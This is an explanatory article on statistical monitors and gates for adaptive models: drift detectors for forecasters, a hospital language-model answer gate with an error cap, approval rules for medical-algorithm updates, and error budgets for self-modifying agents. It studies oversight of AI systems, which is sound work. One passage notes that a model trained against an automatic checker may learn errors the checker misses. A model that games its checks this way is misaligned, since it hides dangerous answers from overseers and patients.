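An e-detector that used every 96th score did better with the frozen model's errors. It detected the shift within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs and raised no alarm in that period of the unshifted runs. With the adapter's errors, it detected the shift in none. In a live test over the whole remaining period, the detector using the frozen model's errors raised an alarm in 43 of 45 shifted runs and 8 of 45 unshifted ones. The median delay was 405 steps with immediate labels and 501 with delayed ones. These rates are measured, not guaranteed, because the dependence in the errors also invalidates the e-detector's guarantee.

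A conformal martingale can miss some changes even when it is computed from a frozen model's errors. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that even a drastic change can leave the p-values evenly spread, so the bets have no pattern to exploit.

### What the remedies achieved

The most direct remedy for overlap is to score only every 96th forecast. Han and colleagues prove that this restores the 5 per cent limit for a perfect scorer with independent errors, because the labels no longer share any values. On saved scores from the real streams, the textbook martingale reached 20 in 3 per cent of the spaced samples, compared with 63 per cent of equally long blocks of consecutive scores. In live use, spacing reduced the number of runs with an alarm from all 45 to 11. But a monitor that receives so few scores reacts slowly, and its median wait for an alarm after the lasting shift was more than 8,000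 steps.

A frozen reference model improves detection but doesn't settle what to do after an alarm. Han and colleagues tried pausing the adapter's learning for 480 steps and, alternatively, also switching to the frozen model's forecasts during the pause. With delayed labels, the median errors compared with those of an adapter left alone were:

| Cause of the alarm | Pause learning | Switch to the frozen model |
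| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupted labels for 5 per cent of the test | 10% higher | 30% lower |
| A genuine, lasting change | 3% higher | 99% higher |

Switching helps if the labels are wrong and hurts if the world has changed, and the alarm alone doesn't show which has happened. The frozen model may also stop being a useful reference. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frozen image classifier's accuracy falls to about 1.3 per cent on a difficult benchmark.

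Another approach needs no alarm because it blends the two forecasts, giving more weight to whichever source has had smaller errors. If later errors are no larger than D, the frozen model's largest error in training, a regret bound guarantees that the blend's total loss exceeds the better source's by at most 8D² ln 2. With delayed labels, the blend's median error was within 0.3 per cent of the frozen model's, and its worst was 17.7 per cent higher. However, the bound applies to loss against the labels the system receives, so lasting corruption of those labels shifts the weights the wrong way.

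A milder response to alarms also reduced divergence to 1 of 450 runs when labels arrived immediately. It did not multiply the filter's uncertainty or let new alarms restart recovery. In 36 runs chosen because the adapter had been useful, the milder response kept a median of 96 per cent of the adapter's benefit when isolated spikes corrupted 5 per cent of the labels. When corruption lasted longer, it usually did worse than the frozen model.

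The spike check worked well without any martingale. With immediate labels, a fixed cutoff kept the average increase in error from isolated spikes to 5 per cent or less on every stream, while the unprotected adapter's error rose by as much as 373 per cent. But the fixed cutoff had no anytime guarantee, and it treated about a third of ordinary steps as spikes, which slowed its response to lasting changes.

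### Checking the assumption before relying on it

Han and Qu recommend that developers publish raw alarm counts on clean data alongside any anytime guarantee. They also call for a null-calibration check, which runs the deployed monitor on data known to satisfy the null hypothesis and counts the alarms. The result can depend on what the check includes, since the monitor passed when it received independent scores and the problem appeared only when the researchers ran the whole learning loop.

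The version of the monitor with a fixed noise estimate passed a check of the whole loop on simulated drift-free data, then raised an alarm in every real run. The simulated labels had fresh noise at every step, so they lacked the overlap and persistent errors of real forecasts. A useful check has to reproduce how labels arrive and how errors persist in actual use.

Both studies cover only forecasting, mainly with one adapter design, and the repeated runs use the same five recordings. Their alarm rates may not carry over to a language model that learns from its users. But the overlap argument applies to any monitor that assumes exchangeable scores but counts the same outcomes in several of them. If a hospital scores a model every day on its last 30 days of cases, each score shares 29 days of data with the one before. Scoring each day's cases only once removes that overlap, though errors may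 still persist from one day to the next.

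## A hospital language model with a five per cent error cap

The false alarms in those forecasting tests came from bets against exchangeability. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses bets that don't assume exchangeability to decide which of a language model's answers to release. The method is a gate, a rule that releases or withholds each answer.

The motivating scenario is a regional hospital that runs its own clinical question-answering model and updates it weekly on its own cases. A rule-based program checks the answers for wrong dosages, contraindications (reasons not to give a patient a drug) and faulty guideline citations, and flags those that fail. Under the hospital's contract, flagged answers may make up at most 5 per cent of the answers released so far. This cap applies at every moment and to this hospital alone.

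Khosravi and Huo tested the method on public benchmark questions in medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics, and marked the answers against answer keys. No hospital took part, and most of the tests used caps well above 5 per cent.

### Three guarantees that miss the contract

A guarantee on the long-run average error rate, such as the one adaptive conformal inference provides, is not enough for the hospital. If 100 of the first 1,000 released answers fail the check, the hospital has already exceeded its cap, even if the average later falls below 5 per cent.

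A bound averaged over many hospitals doesn't protect any particular hospital, since it can hold even if one hospital receives a model that always fails, as in the earlier example.

The third guarantee bounds marginal risk, but the contract limits selective risk. Marginal risk is the number of bad released answers as a share of all answers, including withheld ones. Selective risk is the share of released answers that are bad. If the model answers 1,000 questions and the gate releases 200 answers, 40 of them bad, marginal risk is 4 per cent and selective risk is 20 per cent. Khosravi and Huo adapted the method of Xu and colleagues, which controls marginal risk, and ran it on simulated data with a 10 per cent cap. Marginal risk was 4.2 per cent, but selective risk was 14.7 per cent. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that selective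 risk is harder to bound because the number of released answers is random.

However, no gate that ever releases an answer can guarantee the literal contract on arbitrary data. If the first released answer fails the check, the flag rate at that moment is 100 per cent. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses this argument to prove the result for gates that see marks only on released answers, but marks on withheld answers would not help with the first release.

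Kotte also shows how much a gate must withhold. Let μ be the flag rate if the hospital released everything, and α the cap. Even if every withheld answer is a bad one, the gate has to withhold at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of all answers. One of the medical models in Khosravi and Huo's tests got 31.5 per cent of its questions wrong. With a 5 per cent cap, a gate would have to withhold at least 28 per cent of that model's answers, and more if it can't tell exactly which ones are wrong.

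### Certifying a confidence threshold

For each question, the model generates five answers and proposes the most common one. Its score is the share of the five that disagree with it, so a low score means high confidence. Khosravi and Huo use separate questions to adjust the scores so that higher scores correspond to higher flag rates. They then set up a grid of 15 thresholds. A gate with threshold q releases every answer that scores q or less.

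Each threshold has its own e-process, which tests the null hypothesis that releasing answers at that threshold is unsafe, meaning that their chance of failing the check is at least α. The wealth starts at 1, and each answer that scores q or less multiplies it by

1 − λ(V − α),

where V is 1 if the answer fails the check and 0 if it passes, and λ is a stake chosen before the mark is known. Passes therefore raise the wealth and failures reduce it, and high wealth gives permission to release, as in the method of Xu and colleagues.

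The 15 tests share one error level, δ. In the basic version each gets δ/30, so with δ = 0.10 a threshold is certified when its wealth reaches 300. If a threshold has been unsafe all along, Ville's inequality limits the chance that it is ever certified to 1 in 300, and these chances add up to at most 5 per cent over all 15 thresholds. The gate uses the loosest certified threshold and releases nothing until there is one. The checker also marks withheld answers, because looser thresholds could not be tested without those marks.

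The gate decides on each answer before it uses that answer's mark. If the checker is fast enough to run before release, the hospital doesn't need this method, because it can withhold every flagged answer. The method is useful when marks arrive later, for example from a slow check or a human reviewer.

Khosravi and Huo prove that the expected wait for a certificate grows at most in proportion to log(1/δ)/η², where η measures how far the threshold is on the safe side. No test can improve on this rate, but the constants matter at a 5 per cent cap. Their formula sets the stake to the safety margin observed so far, divided by (1 − α)². If every result so far is a pass, the stake is 0.055, and each further pass multiplies the wealth by 1.0028. Starting from 1, the wealth takes about 2,060 consecutive passes to reach 300.

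If 2 per cent of the answers below a threshold fail, certification takes about 5,800 answers. At 100 such answers a day, the hospital would update its model eight times before releasing anything. The largest stake the method allows, 0.526, would cut the wait to about 490 answers. Khosravi and Huo instead shorten the wait by starting the bets on calibration data before release.

### The theorem and its slack

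Let N be the number of answers released by step T, and R_T the share of them that failed the check. The main theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, for every T at once,

R_T ≤ α + ν + c₁√(ℓ/N) + c₂ℓ/N, where ℓ = ln(1/δ) + ln ln(eN + e).

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and ν is an allowance for drift, averaged over the released answers. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The model and the scores are fixed before the current answer's mark is known, so the mark can affect only later answers.
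- A looser threshold releases everything that a tighter one does, and its flag rate is at least as high.
- The loosest safe threshold never falls within a period. A period is the time between restarts, or the whole deployment if there are none.
- The designer's drift allowance is at least as large as the actual drift, meaning the amount by which the flag rate at a supposedly safe threshold rises above the cap.

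The checker must also be deterministic, so that the same answer always gets the same mark. The theorem does not require exchangeability.

The constants in the proof show how large the slack is without drift. With δ = 0.10, as in most of the tests, and a 5 per cent cap, they give:

| Answers released | Slack | Failures within the theorem's bound | Failures within the contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
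| 128 | 15.7 points | 26 | 6 |
| 1,024 | 5.8 points | 111 | 51 |
| 16,384 | 1.5 points | 1,069 | 819 |

The bound is weakest in the early period, when a cluster of failures would already breach the contract. With δ = 0.10, the stated confidence is also only 80 per cent, so as many as one hospital in five could exceed even the looser bound. Lowering δ to 0.025 raises the confidence to 95 per cent and increases the slack after 128 answers only slightly, from 15.7 to 17.4 points.

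### 526 failures in a row

An anytime guarantee on a running average allows a long run of failures after a good record. Suppose 10,000 released answers all pass the check and the next 526 all fail. The flag rate is then 526/10,526, just under 5 per cent, so the hospital has kept to its contract at every moment. The theorem's bound adds some slack to the 5 per cent, so it would allow about 740 failures in a row.

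The proof also contains a stronger result about single answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gate always uses a threshold that is safe at that moment. If so, each released answer has at most a 5 per cent chance of failing, given everything that has happened before it, and the chance that the next ten released answers all fail is at most about 1 in 10 trillion.

This result depends on the assumption that the loosest safe threshold never drops during a period. A bad weekly update could violate that assumption by making the model confidently wrong. The basic version of the method never withdraws a certificate, so it would keep releasing the wrong answers even after the 526th failure.

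A second version cancels all certificates and restarts the bets at preset times. Khosravi and Huo recommend periods of 1,000 to 2,000 answers, or 200 to 500 if the updates are aggressive. The longer periods still leave room for hundreds of failures after a bad update. At a 5 per cent cap, the gate would also release nothing after the first restart under the published stake formula. Keeping the total error level fixed raises the required wealth to 987 in the second period, which takes about 2,500 passes in a row, and the period would end before then. With the largest allowed stake, about 265 passes would be enough.

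In one live test on mathematics problems, the estimated safe threshold fell at three of seven updates. Each estimate used only 100 problems, so some of these falls may be due to chance, but the test gives little reason to assume that the threshold never falls.

A limit on recent errors would stop a long clean record from offsetting a run of failures. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) puts an upper bound on the error rate over a window of the most recent predictions, at all times up to a fixed horizon. With a window of 1,000 predictions, a 5 per cent limit allows 50 errors, however good the earlier record was. If the upper bound exceeds the limit, the system abstains or hands cases to a person. The method needs correct answers for a random sample of each window, and a model can keep making errors while those answers are delayed.

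### Replayed and reordered questions

Khosravi and Huo's largest experiment used eight benchmarks, six caps from 5 to 30 per cent, and ten random orderings for each combination, or 480 streams in total. Without a gate, the models got between 5 and 34 per cent of questions wrong. Excluding the first 500 released answers, the new method's error rate never exceeded the cap in any stream.

At a 5 per cent cap, however, it released answers on only one benchmark, a set of school mathematics problems. It released 72 per cent of the answers there, of which 2.6 per cent were wrong. It released nothing on the medical benchmarks at that cap, because no threshold on the grid gave a safe enough group of answers. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, it released nothing at a 10 per cent cap either. At a 20 per cent cap it released 39 per cent of the MedQA answers, of which 11.4 per cent were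 wrong. It released nothing in 15 of the 48 combinations of benchmark and cap.

Conformal risk control, which sets one threshold from calibration data, also had no violations but released nothing in 26 combinations. NEX-Conf, a conformal method that gives calibration examples different weights, exceeded the cap in 142 of the 480 streams. Adaptive conformal inference and four other online rules each exceeded it in at least 32 of the 48 combinations. Some of these rules, such as releasing everything, are not designed to keep to a cap.

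Zero violations across so many streams is weaker evidence than it appears. Each stream replayed the same recorded answers 30 times in shuffled order, so after the first pass the gate received only answers whose marks it had already been given. The count also left out the 500 answers for which the theorem gives the least protection.

The 160 adversarial streams covered 16 settings based on MedQA and the mathematics problems. Thirteen settings used harder orderings, such as easy questions before hard ones, and three kept a random order for comparison. The table shows these streams beside four of the live tests described below. "Learn then test" is another method that sets its threshold in advance.

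| Method | Adversarial streams over the cap (of 160) | Adversarial settings with nothing released (of 16) | Live settings with no violations (of 4) | Lowest share released in a live setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 9 | 4 | 52% |
| Conformal risk control | 36 | 9 | 4 | 3% |
| Learn then test | 40 | 10 | 4 | 14% |
| NEX-Conf | 99 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 135 | 0 | 1 | 91% |
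| Release everything | 160 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The method did better than its rivals here, but in more than half of the adversarial settings it stayed within the cap by releasing no answers. Kotte found a similar contrast after calibrating gates on one dataset and using them on another, with a 10 per cent cap and base error rates of at least 40 per cent. Adaptive conformal inference exceeded the cap in 14 of 16 transfers at every step size tested. A gate related to Khosravi and Huo's stayed within the cap in all 16, and it released 65 to 97 per cent of answers on other streams where the cap was achievable.

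### Models that changed during the test

The live experiments come closest to the hospital scenario. Five runs produced 10,300 rounds, each one answer to one question. After every 100 answers, Khosravi and Huo trained the model further on its own correct answers. Two runs used Med42-8B, the clinical model named in the scenario. The error caps in the main results ranged from 15 to 40 per cent.

They reported no violations in 100 replays, and the gate released more than half of the answers in each of the five settings. With Med42-8B on MedQA and a cap of 25 per cent, it released 52 per cent of answers, and 19.8 per cent of those were wrong. On HEAD-QA, a Spanish health licensing exam, it released nothing at caps of 20 and 25 per cent. At a cap of 30 per cent, it released 91 per cent of answers, and 27.2 per cent of those were wrong, only slightly better than the 28.5 per cent without the gate.

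These replays also went through each recording five times in shuffled order. Shuffling mixes answers from before and after the updates, so the experiments show little about a model that starts well and then gets worse, which the third assumption excludes.

The count of violations in the mathematics run is also lenient. It again leaves out the first 500 released answers, and it includes only error rates above the cap plus the theorem's slack. In at least one replay, the running error rate reached 57.7 per cent after those 500 answers, against a cap of 40 per cent. The constants in the proof would put the limit, including slack, at about 48 per cent after 500 released answers, so the reported count of zero seems to depend on a larger allowance.

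Another experiment checked only a random share of the answers, as a hospital might if checks were expensive. With a 40 per cent error cap on 200 mathematics problems, the method had violations in 1 of 20 runs when it checked every answer, in 3 when it checked half, and in 6 when it checked a tenth. The average error rate stayed below the cap throughout. The wait for the first certificate rose from 70 answers when every answer was checked to 705 when a tenth were, close to the tenfold increase the theory predicts.

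### Errors the checker cannot see

The guarantee covers only what the checker flags. The hospital's checker looks for three kinds of fault, so an answer with a wrong diagnosis could pass if its dosage and citations were correct. If the checker catches only half of all harmful answers, a flag rate of 5 per cent means about another 5 per cent of released answers are harmful but unflagged. A faulty citation and a fatal dose also count equally towards the cap.

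Khosravi and Huo simulated an unreliable checker by reversing 20 per cent of its marks at random. The average error rate was 21.7 per cent, still below the cap of 30 per cent. The share of answers released fell from 60 to 35 per cent. But random mistakes are easier to handle than a consistent blind spot, and Khosravi and Huo leave imperfect checkers, such as another language model, to future work.

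The models in this scenario are trained by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which favours answers that pass an automatic check. If the hospital uses the same checker for training and for the contract, the weekly updates may teach the model to make errors that the checker misses. The flag rate could then fall while the answers become more dangerous.

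## Approving updates to medical algorithms

The gate in that scenario checks a model's answers, not its updates. Medical device regulators want evidence about a new version before patients depend on it. But a device can become much worse through a long series of approvals that are each reasonable on their own.

### Ten small steps down

Suppose a model reads scans with 90 per cent accuracy, and the regulator accepts any new version that is at most 1 percentage point less accurate than the current one. Some allowance makes sense, because a new version may be cheaper or work with more scanners, and no finite test can prove that two versions have exactly the same accuracy. But if each of ten successive versions is 1 point less accurate than the one before, the tenth is 80 per cent accurate and makes twice as many errors as the original, even though every approval followed the rule.

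Statisticians call this bio-creep. The term comes from non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one.

Larger samples don't prevent performance from declining over a series of approvals. Suppose the regulator approves a new version only if the data show, at the 5 per cent level, that it is less than 1 point worse than the current one. If the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.2 points, a version that is truly 0.5 points worse passes about 80 per cent of the time, and ten such approvals lower performance by 5 points. With a standard error of 0.05 points, a version that is 0.9 points worse passes about 64 per cent of the time, and ten such approvals lower performance by 9 points. All these approvals are correct under the rule, so a limit on false approvals would not stop them.

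The regulator could compare every new version with the first one, which would keep accuracy at 89 per cent or above. But if the model had since improved to 95 per cent, a single update could then lower its accuracy to 89. Comparing each new version with all the approved ones solves both problems. After the improvement to 95 per cent, the lowest acceptable accuracy would be 94.

### Limiting bad approvals

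*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) turned this idea into a statistical procedure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had just proposed letting companies update medical software without a new review if they followed a protocol agreed in advance, but it had not specified how to decide which updates to allow. Feng and colleagues' procedure lets the developer propose any change, including a harmful one. They point out that companies have profited from pointless changes to medical products, for example by extending a patent or making comparisons harder for competitors.

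They judge a diagnostic model by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version is acceptable compared with an old one if neither measure falls by more than a margin, 5 points in their simulations, and at least one rises. Bio-creep is still possible under this definition. If one version loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 of specificity, and the next gains 1.25 points of sensitivity and loses 2.5 of specificity, each is acceptable compared with its predecessor, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

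Feng and colleagues therefore define a bad approval as one where the new version is unacceptable next to any previously approved version. Their first error rate is the expected bad approval count over a window of W steps, and their first policy ensures that

E[bad approvals from step T − W to step T] ≤ α, for every T.

The policy gives each proposed version t its own error level α_t and a maximum waiting time. It tests the version only on data collected after the proposal, so the developer can't have fitted the version to that data. The version has to pass a comparison with every approved version, starting with the oldest. If it fails one, testing stops until the next planned look at the data.

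Each comparison can use the full level α_t, because a bad approval requires a version to pass the first comparison it should fail, which happens with probability at most α_t. The expected number of bad approvals in a window is therefore at most the sum of the levels of the tests in that window, and the policy keeps this sum at or below α.

The probability of at least one bad approval can't exceed the expected number of bad approvals. With a finite window, the policy therefore gives a per-time guarantee that the chance of a bad approval in any window chosen in advance is at most α. If the window is infinite, this becomes an anytime guarantee that the chance of ever approving a bad update is at most α. Feng and colleagues used α = 0.2 and W = 15 in their simulations. If a company proposed one version a month, these settings would allow about 1.5 bad approvals in ten years, on average.

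### Why approvals dry up

The policy uses part of its error allowance each time it starts testing a version, and recovers that part when the test leaves the window. With an infinite window it recovers nothing, so the significance levels for later versions must shrink towards zero. Agents that modify themselves under a fixed error allowance have the same problem.

A worked example shows how quickly the policy would stop approving good updates. Take an improved version that a single test at the 5 per cent level would approve 80 per cent of the time. Let the total allowance be 0.2, and suppose that with an infinite window the n-th proposal gets 0.2/[n(n+1)], so that the levels never add up to more than 0.2. With the same amount of data for every proposal and only one comparison to pass, the chances of approval are:

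| Proposal | Error level | Chance of approving the improved version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st, infinite window | 10% | 89% |
| 10th, infinite window | 0.18% | 34% |
| 100th, infinite window | 0.002% | 5% |
| Any, allowance spread over 15 steps | 1.3% | 61% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without a large loss of performance. They suggest that human experts review the device thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between.

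### Earning a larger allowance

Their second policy rewards a developer for real progress. It designates some approved versions as benchmarks. A new benchmark has to be better than the previous one on at least one measure and worse on neither, with no margin. In each window, the policy limits two ratios:

bad approval ratio = bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks)

bad benchmark ratio = bad benchmarks / (1 + new benchmarks).

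Each new benchmark therefore allows more errors. With a limit of 0.2 and four new benchmarks in a window, the total error level can reach 1 instead of 0.2. The denominator counts benchmarks rather than approvals because a developer could easily inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable when compared with the other.

This is an on-average guarantee, suited to a regulator who tolerates occasional declines if the device improves overall. The theorem limits the expected number of errors divided by the expected denominator. That ratio could be as low as about 0.18 (1/5.5) even if half of all developers each made two bad approvals and no progress, as long as the other half each had nine benchmarks and no errors. The policy is stricter than the ratio because it ties the error it allows in each run to the benchmarks found in that run.

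### Six policies in simulation

Feng and colleagues compared their two policies with four simpler ones, using 50 simulated runs per scenario. In the first scenario below, proposals alternately sacrifice sensitivity and specificity, as in the example above. In the second, proposals improve for 15 steps, then switch between declining and improving every ten steps. In the third, each proposal is 4 points better than the current version on both measures.

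| Policy | A new version must be acceptable next to | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: most bad approvals in a window, on average | Large gains: average sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never update | No updates allowed | 78.8% | 0 | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | Nothing | Model becomes useless | 15 | 79.0% |
| Baseline | The first version | 77.9% | 6.3 | 77.9% |
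| Reset | The latest approved version | 71.5% | 0.02 | 77.1% |
| Bad approval count | Every approved version | 77.8% | 0 | 75.3% |
| Approval and benchmark ratios | Every approved version | 77.7% | 0 | 75.7% |

Reset suffered from bio-creep. Over 200 steps of gradual decline, it approved about nine updates, and both measures fell by about 7 points. The two policies with error control approved about one update each and lost about 1 point. Baseline did worse when proposals rose and fell. It approved 42 updates in 100 steps and ended at 74.9 per cent sensitivity, compared with 79.9 per cent for the policies with error control, which approved only two. Reset ended slightly higher, at 80.1 per cent, so how well a policy performs can depend on the developer's proposals.

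Error control delays good updates. When updates brought large gains, all the policies that allowed them ended at about 80 per cent sensitivity, but the two with error control took longer to get there. In another scenario, the developer retrained the same model on a growing dataset. Sensitivity averaged 92.2 per cent over 40 steps if the regulator approved everything, and 82.5 per cent under either policy with error control. Patients diagnosed during the delay are assessed by a less sensitive algorithm, but the regulator doesn't know in advance whether the developer's proposals will be good.

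### When the patients change

These guarantees assume that the patient population stays the same, or at least that a version acceptable now will still be acceptable later. Feng and colleagues simulated a case where this assumption fails. Each proposal was worse than the current version on average but better at certain moments, and the first policy sometimes approved one at such a moment. Final sensitivity was 63.3 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for the original version.

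*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) bounds a different quantity, the average loss of whatever is in use. Existing methods for data that change over time limit regret against the best sequence of versions chosen in hindsight. Feng objects that even the best sequence "could be arbitrarily poor". If every version the developer proposes is dangerous, an approval policy can have low regret and still harm patients. Feng adds that these methods guard against fully adversarial changes, so their error bounds are too wide to be useful over realistic periods.

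The solution is to let the model abstain at a known cost δ, for example by referring the patient to a doctor. Feng's method, learning-to-approve, runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving everything to always abstaining. It reweights them after each batch of cases, much as the Hedge method reweights candidate policies. Always abstaining has a loss of exactly δ, so low regret against that strategy also means a low absolute loss. With suitable settings, the method guarantees over T steps that

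E[average loss] ≤ δ + ε,

where ε is a chosen margin. As with other averages, a good record can offset a bad period.

The margin can be large. For m strategies and a learning rate λ, the standard bound on average loss is

[λδ + (ln m)/T]/(1 − e^(−λ)).

With ten strategies, 50 steps and δ = 0.15, the best learning rate is about 0.7 and the bound is 0.30, twice the loss from abstaining. Feng gets the same bound with a learning rate almost three times as high, which speeds up the approval of good updates. To do this, Feng has to assume a limit on how far any version's expected loss can rise above its recent average.

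In four simulated settings, the version with 12 strategies did at least as well as the best of four fixed strategies. Feng also used records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients to simulate a developer retraining a model every quarter to predict deaths in hospital. The original model's average loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years, so leaving a model unchanged isn't safe either. Learning-to-approve kept the average loss at about 0.08. Approving every update did slightly better, at 0.075, but without a guarantee. The method tracks only one measure of performance, so it could miss a decline in sensitivity or in performance for one group of patients. It also needs correct labels for a representative sample at every step.

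### What regulators require

The American and European rules on planned updates mainly require the manufacturer to decide in advance what may change. Neither set of rules limits the probability of error across a whole series of updates.

| | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before release | Describe the planned changes, the tests each must pass and the risks | Fix the changes to the system and its performance, and include them in the initial assessment |
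| At each update | Follow the plan, and withhold a version that fails its tests | Stay within the changes fixed in advance, or undergo a new assessment |
| After an update | Record the change, update the labelling and inform users | Monitor the system under a post-market plan |
| Error limit for the whole series | None | None |

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without further review. These plans are optional, according to a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025).

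The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. The guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers must follow a plan once the FDA authorizes it. According to the previous version, reproduced in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), the FDA can seize a device or seek an injunction if the manufacturer departs from the plan.

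That version, from December 2024, also recommends testing each update against both the original device and the last modified one, to guard against bio-creep. In the example with a margin of 1 point, an update that took accuracy below 89 per cent should then fail the test against the original, though the device could still gradually lose improvements made since release.

The guidance recommends statistical tests for each planned change and an evaluation of the changes together, but its recommendations on performance evaluation don't limit the total chance of a wrong approval over repeated attempts. If 20 unacceptable versions each have a 5 per cent chance of passing on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

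A similar chain could form between devices. Manufacturers can get many devices cleared by showing they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If that device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under the plan. But once the FDA has cleared the changed version in a later submission, other manufacturers may use it for comparison.

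IntuitionLabs' *FDA PCCP guide for AI/ML software as a medical device* reports that only a small fraction of AI devices have such a plan, and that most are still locked, meaning that they don't change after authorization. In December 2020, Feng noted that the FDA had not yet approved any continuously evolving device. The guidance of December 2024 covers automatic updates, but calls them "an evolving area" and suggests that manufacturers limit what such updates may change.

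*Article 43* of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after release, changes to it and its performance don't count as substantial as long as the provider specified them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The exemption sets no numerical limit on how much performance may decline.

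These obligations don't apply yet. An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the obligations for high-risk systems but left the rule on continued learning unchanged. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

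The amendment also requires the Commission to publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where existing product laws give equal or better protection, so that some of the Act's requirements can be limited for those products.

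## Agents that rewrite themselves under a fixed error budget

Designers of self-modifying agents have worked out how to set a lifetime error limit, which the rules for medical updates lack. Such an agent revises its own prompts, tools, code or weights, and may try thousands of changes. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are very hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data, so *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The test limits the probability that the agent ever adopts a change that is no improvement, however many changes it tries.

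### From a proof to a test

Each attempt to change the agent follows the same steps:

1. The agent proposes a change and may screen it on development data.
2. The gate freezes the candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the test.
3. The gate assigns an error level α_k to this attempt, the k-th, before any results are known.
4. Both versions do the same freshly sampled tasks, and the gate adopts the candidate only if the test passes at level α_k.
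5. The gate records α_k as spent, even if the candidate fails.

Let U(s) be the expected score, from 0 to 1, of version s on a new task. The null hypothesis for attempt k is that the candidate's U is no higher than the current version's. A false adoption occurs if the null hypothesis is true and the gate adopts the candidate.

The proof that false adoptions are rare is short. Let h_k equal 1 if the null hypothesis is true for attempt k and 0 otherwise. The history before the test fixes h_k, although nobody knows its value. A valid test on fresh data adopts with probability at most α_k, given that history, whenever h_k is 1. Therefore

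P(false adoption at attempt k) = E[h_k × P(adoption at k, given the past)] ≤ E[α_k].

Adding up these chances over all attempts gives

P(any false adoption, ever) ≤ E[α₁ + α₂ + …] ≤ δ,

as long as the levels never add up to more than δ. The attempts need not be independent, and the agent may use every earlier result to choose its next candidate. One suitable schedule is α_k = δ/[k(k+1)], the same shrinking series that limits lifetime risk in earlier examples.

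If the scoring rule and the mix of tasks stay fixed, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent's true expected score never falls. The gate tolerates no loss, so it avoids bio-creep, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever improve.

An anytime-valid gate can limit the chance of error in each test without limiting the total number of errors across tests. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares two versions of an agent on the same problems and ignores those where both are right or both are wrong. The gate multiplies its wealth by 1.5 when only the new version is right and by 0.5 when only the old one is. It adopts the new version when this wealth reaches 20, so eight wins in a row from the start are enough. Whenever the tester stops, a useless candidate has at most a 5 per cent chance of adoption, but testing a hundred of them could lead to five false adoptions on average.

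Even that is much stricter than the common practice of keeping any change that raises the score on a small, reused test set. ZayxShawn tried this common rule on small language models with 40 mathematics problems. When one large improvement was available, 30 to 42 per cent of the changes adopted under this rule brought no gain on separate problems. When no real improvement was available, it led to 13 to 21 useless changes per run. The betting gate adopted the large improvement and almost nothing else. But it also reused the 40 problems, and the theorem doesn't cover how that reuse affects later candidates.

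### What the gate prevented and what it cost

Wu and colleagues first tested their gate on a small numerical program whose true performance they could calculate exactly. The program approximates 36 integrals, and each proposed change alters how finely it divides the range of integration. Its score is the share it gets right to within 0.001. They ran each adoption rule 2,000 times, with 40 proposals per run and a screening on eight tasks before any full test.

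| Adoption rule | Runs with a false adoption | Average final score | Paired comparisons per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt whatever passes screening | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Test each candidate at 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Divide a 5% budget among all tests | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Under screening alone, every run with a false adoption included a change that made the program strictly worse. The gate with an error budget had no false adoptions in 2,000 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.19 per cent. It used 8.9 times as much data as screening and raised the final score by less than 2 points. Testing each candidate separately did equally well with slightly less data, so this experiment supports careful testing but not specifically the lifetime budget. When the program had to be accurate to within 0.0001, screening alone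 made no errors and matched the gate's score using a third of the data.

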